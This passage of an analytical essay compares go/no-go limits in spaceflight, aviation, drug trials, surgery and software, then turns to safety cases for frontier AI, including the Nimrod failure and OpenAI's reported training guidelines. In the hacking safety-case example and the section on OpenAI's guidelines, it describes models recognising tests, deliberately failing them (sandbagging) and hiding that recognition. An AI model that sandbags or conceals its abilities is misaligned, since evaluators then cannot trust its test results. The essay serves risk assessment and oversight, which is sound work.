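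Nobody died on the Starliner flight, but NASA classified it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes Challenger and Columbia (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). NASA counted this near miss as a failure, the opposite of how it had treated foam strikes, but took 20 months from the launch to do so.

### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA had a problem much like the O-ring one with Orion, the capsule for its Artemis missions to the Moon. Orion's heat shield is supposed to wear away gradually during re-entry. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in late 2022, it lost charred material in larger pieces than expected, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?*. NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, also reported unexpected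 melting and erosion of the bolts that join the capsule to the module behind it. NASA changed the bolts slightly and put more thermal protection in the gaps around them.

This time NASA looked for the cause before it put people on board. NASA says its engineers took about 200 samples from the heat shield and compared them with readings from sensors inside it. In December 2024 the agency announced that gas had built up inside material that was not porous enough and had cracked it. The path Artemis I took back through the atmosphere had made the pressure worse. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that more porous areas of the same shield had not lost material in the same way. This is good evidence for NASA's explanation because both kinds of material went through the same re-entry.

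The audit had described two possible solutions, a modified shield or a different re-entry path, and NASA changed the path for Artemis II. It shortened the planned distance from 2,300 to around 1,700 nautical miles to reduce time in re-entry, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I*.

NASA flew a crew behind a shield with a known weakness, and Gioino (2026), in *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’*, called the final 13 minutes the mission's most dangerous. But NASA had a much better basis for proceeding than Marshall had in 1986, because it had a tested explanation for the damage and changed the flight in response. Feynman had objected to relying on past flights without understanding what had gone wrong on them.

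The four astronauts splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. After an initial review, NASA said the heat shield had "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified", as Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?* reports. The commander, Reid Wiseman, had seen a little char loss near the shield's edge, which NASA described as minimal. The agency planned a 30-day inspection, then sampling and X-ray scans over the summer.

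One safe return, counted only as a pass, proves very little. The amount of material left on the shield is much more informative, because engineers can compare it with what they predicted from their explanation. That comparison is most convincing if they recorded the prediction before the flight, along with the amount of char loss that would count as a failure. Otherwise they can redefine "as expected" to fit the result, as happened with the acceptable depth of O-ring erosion. The next crewed Artemis flight is due in mid-2027, and WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* predicts that the shield's performance will be pivotal in deciding whether NASA is ready for it.

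## Written limits in aviation, medicine and software

NASA launched the shuttle too rarely for anyone to work out how often people obey a limit. Airlines, drug companies, hospitals and software firms make the same kind of go or no-go decision repeatedly, so their records are more useful. Some of these records show poor compliance. Airline crews, for example, ignore one of their most important limits about 97% of the time when it applies.

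### When a crew should give up on a landing

A plane that comes in too fast, too high or badly lined up may run off the runway. Airlines therefore set criteria for a stabilised approach. If the plane doesn't meet them, the crew must go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and trying again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint the criteria that the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, recommended in 2000. By 1,000 feet above the airport in poor visibility, or 500 feet in clear weather, the plane must be:

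- on the correct flight path, needing only small changes to stay there
- no slower than its reference landing speed and at most 20 knots faster
- descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute
- set up for landing, with its wheels and flaps in position and suitable engine power
- past all its briefings and checklists

Below that height, a plane that stops meeting any of these criteria must go around at once. If an airport requires an unusual approach, there must be a special briefing beforehand. The rule has nearly all the parts of a good threshold, including a procedure for exceptions.

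Crews rarely follow the rule that an unstable approach should end in a go-around. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews land anyway in 95% to 97% of those cases. In 10,000 approaches, 350 to 400 are unstable and should end in a go-around, but only about 10 to 20 of those do.

Unstable approaches do seem to be dangerous. In a 16-year study of planes that ran off the runway, 48% of the landing accidents followed an unstable approach. If 4% of approaches are unstable, the formula for comparing forbidden and permitted ski trips gives

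(0.48/0.04) ÷ (0.52/0.96) ≈ 22,

so a plane is about 22 times as likely to run off the runway after an unstable approach as after a stable one. This is a rough figure, because the two percentages come from different studies. Unstable approaches are also probably more common in bad weather, which is dangerous anyway.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, 65%, by the share of runway accidents that a go-around would have avoided, 83%. This estimate may be too high, because planes running off the runway make up only about a third of all accidents, and other landing accidents may be harder to avoid. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.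 If so, always following the approach criteria would prevent at most about 17% of all accidents (0.26 × 0.65), though crews can also go around when a stable approach goes wrong over the runway.

Going around also has risks. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If every crew obeyed the rule, 10,000 approaches would produce 35 to 40 of these events. Most would be much less serious than a crash, but a limit that forces go-arounds from nearly safe approaches could do more harm than good.

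### Why crews carry on

The Foundation's project surveyed 2,340 pilots. Some had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to recall one event or the other. Pilots recalling a landing rated the situation 2.4 on average on a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable it had seemed, while those recalling a go-around rated it 4.2.

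Pilots who had landed said their own experience influenced them more (an average of 2.7 on a four-point scale) than company pressure did (1.3). Fewer than one in ten said their airline reprimanded crews for going around, but only about half said it reprimanded crews for landing when they shouldn't have, so breaking the rule often had no consequence.

Many pilots also thought the limit was unrealistic. They thought a plane should be on its flight path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500. The Foundation's criteria let a plane circling to land wait until 300 feet to level its wings, so a pilot might reasonably doubt that another plane was unsafe just because it was slightly off its path at 900.

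Crews often said nothing about going around. Among pilots who had gone around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who had landed. The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, describes a Learjet that was too close to the airport to line up with the runway under the company's criteria. Neither pilot called for a go-around, and the captain tried a steep turn instead. The plane hit a commercial building, killing both pilots.

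Blajev and Curtis compare continuing an unstable approach to the normalisation of deviance at NASA. An unstable approach usually ends in a normal landing, so the crew concludes that the rule was unnecessary. But by the rule of three, even 100 such landings without an accident exclude only accident rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence, and no airline would tolerate a rate close to that.

The survey probably makes the pilots who landed look more careless than they were. Random assignment decided which event a pilot recalled, but not how dangerous it was. The pilots who went around had more often encountered wind shear (20% against 13%) and wet or otherwise contaminated runways (12% against 6%). Some of those who landed may have been right that they faced less risk. Still, the pilots who landed tended to agree afterwards that they should have decided differently, while those who went around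 almost never did.

Airline managers had little idea how often pilots followed the go-around rule. Only 34 of the 128 managers in a second survey would estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20%. Managers who estimated their own airline's rate put it at 34% on average. Many airlines had also set their flight-data systems to report an approach only if it broke more than one criterion, although a single breach was supposed to trigger a go-around.

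### What airlines have tried

Blajev and Curtis suggest that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. They also propose that the pilot who isn't flying be required to say at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet whether the plane meets the criteria. At 300 feet the only permitted calls are "stabilized" and "go around". Under the older practice, this pilot spoke up only when something was wrong, so silence could mean that all was well, that he hadn't noticed a problem, or that he was afraid of the captain. A release meeting could use the same method by requiring the head of testing to state aloud whether the model is within each limit. Nobody could then mistake silence for agreement, as managers did on the night before the Challenger launch.

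The 300-foot call would also separate the goal from the limit. Crews would still aim to be stable higher up, but would have more time to correct a small error before they had to go around. Air Canada tried a similar rule with a mandatory limit at 200 feet, and reported that landings from unstable approaches fell by 74%. The new definition may explain part of that fall, since a plane that is unstable at 400 feet and stable at 200 no longer breaks the rule. The airline also introduced the rule as the pandemic began, when flying was far from normal.

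Automatic alerts may help more, because they don't depend on a crew member's willingness to challenge the captain. SafeTEAM, a research project, tested a digital assistant with several airline pilots in a simulator and reported better compliance with the go-around rule. Southwest Airlines has equipped all of its more than 700 Boeing 737s with alerts for flying too fast or too high, according to Newser's *Southwest Adopts 'Powerful Tool' to Prevent Incidents* (2025). Southwest has not yet published results showing whether crews obey them.

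A couple of airlines told the Foundation's researchers that their own compliance was close to 100%. Nobody has checked those figures publicly, but if they are right, the low rate elsewhere is avoidable.

### Looking at a drug trial before it ends

Drug trials need limits for a different reason. If a drug is clearly helping or harming patients, researchers shouldn't keep giving half of them the worse treatment until the trial's planned end. But each early look at the results is another chance for a useless drug to seem effective by luck.

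Suppose a trial has 500 pairs of similar patients. One patient in each pair gets the drug, the other gets a placebo, and the researchers record which does better. If the drug does nothing, each pair is a coin toss. After *n* pairs, the drug's lead (its wins minus its losses) has a standard deviation of √*n*, and researchers conventionally call the result significant if

*z* = lead/√*n*

is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With one test at the end, a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing such a result. If the researchers test after every 100 pairs and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Five tests on entirely separate patients would raise it further, to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The increase is smaller here because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

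Stopping boundaries correct this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised one that is very strict early on and relaxes as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the cut-off at look *k* is

*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

In the example, this works out at the same lead of 46 pairs at every look.

| Pairs so far | Lead needed with a 5% test at each look | Chance of a false positive by then | Lead needed under O'Brien-Fleming | Equivalent significance level |
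|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5% | 46 | 0.0005% |
| 200 | 28 | 8% | 46 | 0.13% |
| 300 | 34 | 11% | 46 | 0.8% |
| 400 | 40 | 13% | 46 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 44 | 14% | 46 | 4.1% |

To stop after 100 pairs, the drug must win 73 of them instead of 60. At the end it needs 273 wins instead of the 272 that would have been enough with a single test. The researchers therefore keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, and the right to stop early costs them almost nothing. (The figures use the normal approximation, which is slightly off for whole numbers of patients.)

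In many large trials, an independent monitoring board of experts with no stake in the drug reviews the results. The company and the doctors running the trial can't see which treatment is ahead, so it is hard for them to reinterpret the limit when a result comes close to it. The board may use its judgement to recommend stopping on weaker evidence than the limit requires if patients are being harmed, or continuing past the limit if the side effects are still unclear. Its recommendation normally goes to the sponsor, so the board doesn't have the final say.

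An AI launch team, by contrast, usually sees every safety score as it arrives. A developer could let an outside group run some of the tests and report only whether the model had crossed a limit. Stopping boundaries are harder to copy, because a drug stays the same during a trial while a model changes between tests. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, and the developer retrains the model after each failure without making it any safer. The results are then independent, so the chance that a dangerous version passes within five attempts is about 23%. A developer could guard against this by requiring a second, larger test for any version that passes after earlier failures.

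### Do results pile up past the cut-off?

When people manipulate results to meet a limit, many of the results may land just past it, much as drug approvals bunch before review deadlines. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this pattern in drug trials, where a company usually needs a result significant at the 5% level. They collected 12,621 results on the main outcomes of 4,977 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry.

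The researchers found no bunching just past the cut-off, though earlier studies had found it in academic journals in the life sciences, economics and business. One company in the registry, Colgate-Palmolive, had reported a value of exactly 5% for 137 of its 150 results, which alone would have created a spike. The researchers took this for a reporting mistake and excluded the company.

In phase III trials, the large late trials on which regulators mainly rely, the number of results from smaller companies jumped at the cut-off and stayed high beyond it. One would expect this pattern if some companies left failed trials unreported, rather than nudging results over the cut-off. Less important outcomes showed no such jump.

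Significant results were also more common in companies' phase III trials (71%) than in their smaller phase II trials (46%). Companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, which could innocently explain the difference. Adda and colleagues matched trials of the same drug across the two phases to estimate how much of the difference came from dropping these drugs. For the ten largest companies, it explained nearly all of the difference, leaving a gap of 3.4 percentage points that could easily be chance. For smaller companies, 18.4 of the 25.8 points remained unexplained.

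That gap doesn't prove concealment. The method assumes that a drug will do about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Larger trials detect real effects more easily, which could explain some of the gap. But drugs that reach phase III were partly lucky in phase II, so they should do worse the second time. The researchers suggest that small companies have more to gain from a good result and less reputation to lose, but they did not test this.

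Large sums of money can therefore depend on a fixed cut-off without widespread manipulation of results close to it. Public records probably help, and Adda and colleagues recommend similar registries in other fields. AI developers could register each safety test and its cut-off before running it, then publish the result whether or not the model passed. A developer that didn't publish every result could follow every published limit and still leave out the tests that went badly.

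### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist requires the team to pause at fixed points, such as before the first incision, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. It works as a go or no-go limit because the surgeon shouldn't continue until the team has confirmed each item.

In the first large study of surgical checklists, Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths and complications fell substantially after hospitals in several countries introduced one. Ontario later made the checklists mandatory, but Urbach and colleagues (2014) found almost no improvement in the province's hospitals.

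Teams may have used the lists differently. Hospitals that join a study have usually chosen to change, and their staff get training and attention. A hospital that must report compliance to a government can meet the requirement by ticking boxes after a hurried conversation or none at all. The first study may also have overstated the benefit, because it compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and any other improvement over that time would have made the checklist look better.

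Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain from a checklist. Suppose skipped steps cause half of all complications in one hospital and a tenth in another. A checklist that prevents four-fifths of those complications would cut the total by 40% in the first hospital and 8% in the second. If staff in the second hospital actually go through the list only half the time, the reduction there is 4%.

An effect that small is hard to detect. If complications fell by 4%, from 4.00% of operations to 3.84%, a study would need about 230,000 operations before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A checklist that takes a few minutes could therefore be worth using even if a large study found no significant difference. The Ontario result is still a reason not to assume that a rule will work everywhere because it worked for its first adopters. A threshold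 that a few AI developers wrote for themselves may likewise not work for others if a law makes all developers adopt it. A regulator can easily check that a developer has filled in a form, but not that anyone was prepared to hold back the model.

### Error budgets

Google popularised the error budget, a limit that software teams use up gradually. Each service has a reliability target, and its error budget is the number of failures the target allows. The team can release new features until the budget is gone. Releases then stop, apart from urgent fixes, until the service meets its target again.

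Suppose a service gets 25 million requests a week and aims to answer 99.9% of them correctly over any four weeks. Its budget is

100,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 100,000 failures.

Ordinary faults cause 5,000 failures a week. A faulty release in week 1 adds 55,000, and another in week 2 adds 40,000.

| End of week | Failures that week | Failures in the last four weeks | New releases |
|---|---|---|---|
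| 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 | Allowed |
| 2 | 45,000 | 105,000 | Stopped |
| 3 | 5,000 | 110,000 | Stopped |
| 4 | 5,000 | 115,000 | Stopped |
| 5 | 5,000 | 60,000 | Allowed |

Assuming no failures before week 1, the freeze in the table lasts three weeks, ending when the first bad release drops out of the count.

The people who want to launch have a good reason to accept this rule, because it also defines when they may take risks. A team with 90,000 allowed failures left doesn't have to argue with cautious colleagues about a slightly untested feature. If a team releases careless code, it loses its next launch, so it bears some of the harm itself. The indicator is also simple, since computers count the failures as they happen.

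The public case for error budgets rests largely on Google's account of why it likes them. That account explains the reasoning well but doesn't compare similar services with and without a budget. A company could also raise its budget whenever the rule became inconvenient, and outsiders would rarely know.

An error budget could suit the less serious failures of an AI model, such as wrong answers about a product or needless refusals, but it is a poor fit for severe harm because it counts only failures that have already happened. A service with a perfect record would have its whole budget available on the day of a disastrous release. CrowdStrike would probably have had plenty left before its outage in July 2024. For a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, a developer would have to count warning signs instead, as Feynman did with the shuttle's engines. Even then, the developer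 should not treat the unused budget as permission to take risks.

### What makes a limit bind

These fields differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause, and only aviation has a good count of how often people obey the limits. But the go-around rule has an obvious weakness that the best rules in the other fields avoid. The pilot who has broken the limit must also enforce it, with seconds to decide and the runway in sight, and usually nobody asks about it afterwards. In a drug trial, the board sees the result first, and in software, an automatic count can stop the next release. A developer's release process has the same weakness as the go-around rule if the launch team runs the tests, reads the scores and decides whether to hold the release.

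Pilots also ignore the rule partly because they think it catches too many safe approaches. This is a problem for wide safety margins, because staff learn from each needless hold that the limit doesn't mean much. One answer is to require a mild action at the early warning and a full hold only at a level staff agree is dangerous, much as with the 300-foot call. This works only if the second level is low enough to leave time to act.

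The limits also differ in how soon people learn that they were wrong to ignore them. Software teams see failures within minutes, while most pilots will never have an accident however many unstable approaches they continue. Like those pilots, AI developers get little feedback on severe harm, but they can count how often results cross a limit. If a developer recorded each case and what the team then did, and someone outside the launch team published the totals, a compliance rate of 3% would at least be easy to notice.

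## Safety cases and the search for counter-evidence

A developer can stay within every limit it has set and still release a dangerous model. The developer may have set no limit for the danger that matters, as NASA had none for the temperature of the shuttle's booster joints, or its test may have missed what the model can do. A safety case can help with both problems. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it similarly and add that the argument has to be defensible. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may not look hard for reasons to reject the system.

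### What a safety case contains

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public and believes the model can't help unskilled criminals break into company networks. The developer's safety case would have four parts.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, public access to the model will not meaningfully help unskilled criminals break into company networks |
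| Context | The model runs on the developer's own servers, can browse the web, and works for at most two hours on each request |
| Evidence | The model broke into 1 of 50 practice networks. In a trial, 40 novices who had the model did no better at hacking than 40 who didn't |
| Argument | Real networks are harder to break into than the practice ones, so the model will rarely succeed on its own, and the trial shows that it doesn't make novices more successful either |

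Once the developer has set out the parts, a reviewer can see how much each one supports. One success in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The trial is also so small that, even if the model raised the novices' success rate from 10% to 30%, it would show no significant difference about 40% of the time.

A safety case covers only the context it describes. If the developer later lets the model work for two days on each request, it needs a new case, just as Ariane 5's engineers needed new evidence for software reused from Ariane 4. The context should also include the ways people might misuse the model, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list these systematically.

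Under an if-then commitment based on a capability threshold, a developer that never finds the dangerous capability can carry on. A safety case also requires the developer to explain why not finding the capability is a good reason to believe that the model lacks it.

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers could point out that the boosters met every written temperature limit. A safety case would have required somebody to give a reason to believe that the joints would seal at 31°F, and nobody had one. But a threshold gives a clearer answer, because two reasonable people can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. A launch date can also influence that judgement as easily as any other.

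### Two reasons to doubt the claim

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument in a safety case. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false.

In the hacking example, an undercutting defeater is that the model may have recognised the practice networks as a test and deliberately failed. The 49 failures would then no longer be a good reason to believe that the model can't hack, though this wouldn't show that it can. Researchers have already seen such sandbagging in experiments.

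The developer could answer this defeater by training a copy of the model on similar networks and rewarding it for breaking in. A model that had been holding back would probably improve sharply after a little training. If the copy breaks into only 2 of 50 new networks, deliberate failure becomes less likely. If it breaks into 20, the original may have been failing deliberately, although the training may instead have taught the copy new skills.

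Now suppose outside testers give the model better software and it breaks into 6 of 20 practice networks. This is a rebutting defeater. The developer might reply that the testers were experts who told the model which machine to attack next, which a novice couldn't do. The developer should check whether this is true by giving novices the same software. If they succeed too, the original claim is false and the developer has to change the system.

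The developer could then add safeguards and argue that criminals can't get the model to use its ability. That is a different safety case and needs different evidence, such as how often attackers get past the safeguards. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 after uncertain test results were moving towards this kind of argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a cyber misuse safety case in which the developer claims that "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". The evidence for this claim has a defeater, a reason to doubt it. The developer can rebut the defeater, reduce the problem, or perhaps rework the case and treat what remains as a residual doubt, a risk that people knowingly accept if they deploy the system. The word "all" makes the claim very hard to support. Monitoring that caught 20 out of 20 staged attacks could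 still miss about one in seven attacks.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

Honest, equally skilled testers can report different results if they set out to show different things. Testers who want to show that a model can't hack may reasonably stop after 49 failures in 50 attempts, while testers who want to show that it can would treat those failures as a reason to try other tools or give the model more time.

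Leveson's approach still requires an argument. If engineers look for danger and find none, somebody has to explain why the search was good enough to justify a release. That explanation is a kind of safety case, but a better one than the developer would have written without the search.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, had led the independent Nimrod Review, which was published in October 2009 and made 90 recommendations.

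BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. XV230 caught fire about 18 months after the work ended.

The Review found that the authors had missed two critical fire risks, one from the hot cross-feed duct and one from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in the air. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave identified the duct as the ignition source, and that new evidence pointed to an overflow as the source of the fuel. The authors had therefore missed the ignition source and probably the fuel source.

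Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the resulting safety case as an exercise in documentation rather than analysis. The people who wrote it were relying on the argument from recent success, which a safety case ought to test. The flight record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because flights before the refuelling modification could not reveal the risks it added.

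The assumption that the aircraft was safe fits Leveson's criticism closely. But the Review also called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence as well as complacency, which weakens the support for her argument. An incompetent team might have missed the duct even if it had been told to find every way the aircraft could catch fire.

According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the Review concluded that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss. That is easier to conclude now that the relevant duct is known, but a hot pipe where fuel could reach it is an obvious hazard in an aircraft, and the people preparing the safety case had four years to look for it.

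Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had already warned that safety cases were "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". After the Nimrod Review, Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* listed six principles for better cases, including that they be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". A short case written by the people who run the system is probably more useful than a long one from consultants. But a developer can also shorten a case by leaving out its problems, so the developer should keep a full record of the defeaters even if the main argument is only a few pages long.

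### Making people look for problems

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the safety of computer systems, designed the Assurance 2.0 method partly to counter confirmation bias. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires anyone writing a safety case to search for defeaters, write counterclaims and opposing cases, and record the defeaters they have answered.

Developers should also make the argument deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if every premise is. This exposes missing premises. For example, "The model failed on the practice networks, so it will fail on real ones" becomes deductive only if the developer adds that any model able to break into a real network would have broken into more of the practice ones. A reviewer can then ask whether that premise holds for a model that recognises when it is being tested.

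An opposing case goes further than a list of objections, because a second team would argue that the model will help unskilled criminals and would get its own testing time to support that view. If the second team's best argument is weak, the developer has learned something useful. But the second team must be willing to embarrass the launch team, and its members may be less willing if they expect to work for the same managers next year.

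A record of defeaters can also become a formality, since a team could list 40 weak objections, answer them all and look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a method for characterising and managing defeaters. Whatever format a team uses, it should write down what result would settle each defeater before it runs the test, because otherwise it may accept any result as an answer.

Teams can also estimate how many defeaters they have missed. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's defeaters, so it has probably found about half of all the defeaters there are. The estimated total is therefore

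12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the two teams have found 16 defeaters, so about 4 remain. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

*CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to find defeaters. The models could produce many objections with little human effort. But two teams using the same model would probably get similar lists, so the overlap would be almost no evidence that they had found everything. A developer would also be unwise to rely on a model for objections to that model's own release.

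Independent reviewers are another common safeguard against confirmation bias. The Nimrod had one, QinetiQ, but the Review found it partly responsible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. A reviewer from another company may still share the belief that the system is safe. It needs enough time and access to run its own tests, and it should be able to refuse approval without losing its next contract.

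### Putting a number on confidence

Reviewers might prefer a safety case that ends with a number, such as 95% confidence in the claim. The obvious method is to estimate the probability of each premise and multiply. If an argument has eight premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95⁸ ≈ 66%,

provided that they are independent. If they are not, the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It would be 95% if the premises were all true or all false together, and 60% if no two of them could be false at once. The answer therefore depends heavily on how the premises are related, which the authors may know very little about. And if the argument is deductive, the result is only a minimum for the claim, which could be true for some other reason.

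Assurance 2.0 instead uses confirmation measures, which show how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. One of them, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probability of a claim *C* before and after seeing evidence *E*:

ln [P(*C* | *E*) ÷ P(*C*)].

Suppose reviewers think there is a 60% chance that the model lacks the hacking ability. A model without the ability would get a low test score 98% of the time, and a model with it would do so 20% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model lacks the ability rises to

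(0.6 × 0.98) ÷ (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.20) ≈ 88%,

and the measure is ln(0.88/0.60), or about 0.38. If reviewers come to believe that a dangerous model would hide its ability often enough to get a low score 70% of the time, the same test result supports the claim much less.

| Evidence | Probability before | Probability after | Keynes measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, if a dangerous model would rarely hide its ability | 60% | 88% | 0.38 |
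| Low score, if a dangerous model would often hide its ability | 60% | 68% | 0.12 |
| Conclusive proof | 60% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Conclusive proof of a claim that people already believed | 95% | 100% | 0.05 |

The table shows why it would be hard to set one cut-off for the measure. Conclusive proof gets a lower value than a doubtful test if people were already fairly sure of the claim. A developer could still use the measure to compare two tests of the same claim, or to see how much damage a defeater does. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and for a new AI model those are mostly guesses.

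Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much evidence is enough, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes, presumably because it depends on how much harm the system could do. They also set residual doubts aside when they weigh evidence. Evidence can therefore score well despite a serious doubt, so reviewers must read the doubts separately. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies their method, argues that no single number can express confidence and recommends looking at the support for a claim, the objections to it and the remaining doubts.

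### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. No published study seems to have compared accident rates in organisations that write them with rates in similar organisations that don't. Supporters mostly rely on the method's logic and its long use in dangerous industries, while critics cite failures such as the Nimrod safety case.

A good comparison would be difficult. Regulators often impose safety cases on a whole industry after a disaster, which leaves no unaffected comparison group, and they often introduce other reforms at the same time. Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose an industry has ten in the decade before the change and five in the decade after. Even if the change had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 15% of the time.

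The Nimrod safety case is a poor guide to the average one, since it was investigated because of a crash. Another engineer may have found a hot pipe while writing a safety case and moved it, preventing an accident that nobody will hear about. Risktec notes that Britain's military had introduced its safety case system only in 2002, so the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had little experience. But Risktec says that industries with a longer history of safety cases have struggled with them too.

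Organisations could at least count the changes they make to a system because of its safety case. A case that leads to ten design changes may not have prevented an accident, but the people who wrote it clearly did more than fill in a form. If several years of work lead to no changes, either the system was already excellent or the people writing the case weren't really looking for problems.

### From proposals to OpenAI's training runs

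Researchers began to propose detailed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four types of argument a developer could use. The simplest is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy. By 2025 researchers were working through specific claims and defeaters, as in the example about detecting cyberattacks.

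Arguments from inability become harder to make as models improve. A developer could have argued that an early chatbot was unable to hack, but OpenAI could not argue this about GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Even when such an argument works, it applies only to the model the developer tested. More training can give a model new abilities, so the developer needs to repeat the tests.

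This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI required a positive reason to go ahead, as a safety case does.

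On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making something similar a general requirement, under which developers would have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The proposed requirement is therefore weaker than a safety case, and its emphasis on documentation is a little worrying because the Nimrod's safety case became a paperwork exercise.

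The guidelines themselves are more demanding than that word suggests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the technical measures:

- check training data for tasks that reward a model for cheating
- use partly trained models to attack the sandbox and the research systems around it
- keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
- monitor runs live, and pause one automatically before it leads to harm

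OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model recognises when it is being tested and to set levels of recognition that would block progress. Developers could then measure one of the most serious defeaters for any claim based on testing. A model might learn to hide its recognition, so a low reading would not remove all doubt. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and a developer would need further arguments before giving the model to its staff or the public.

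thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if developers followed them fully, but doubts that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because people can't list a risk they haven't thought of. Better searches for defeaters would help with this, but no search can show that the list is complete.

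By 18 November, OpenAI had said that it was using new processes, including safety cases, and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these changes slowed its releases. That is mildly encouraging, since mere paperwork would probably not delay releases much.

### Who would review the case, and what would fail it

Under the September guidelines, colleagues would write dissents before a run, describing how it might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes. The dissents come closer to Leveson's advice than any other part of the plan. They will be much more useful if the approvers have to answer each one in writing.

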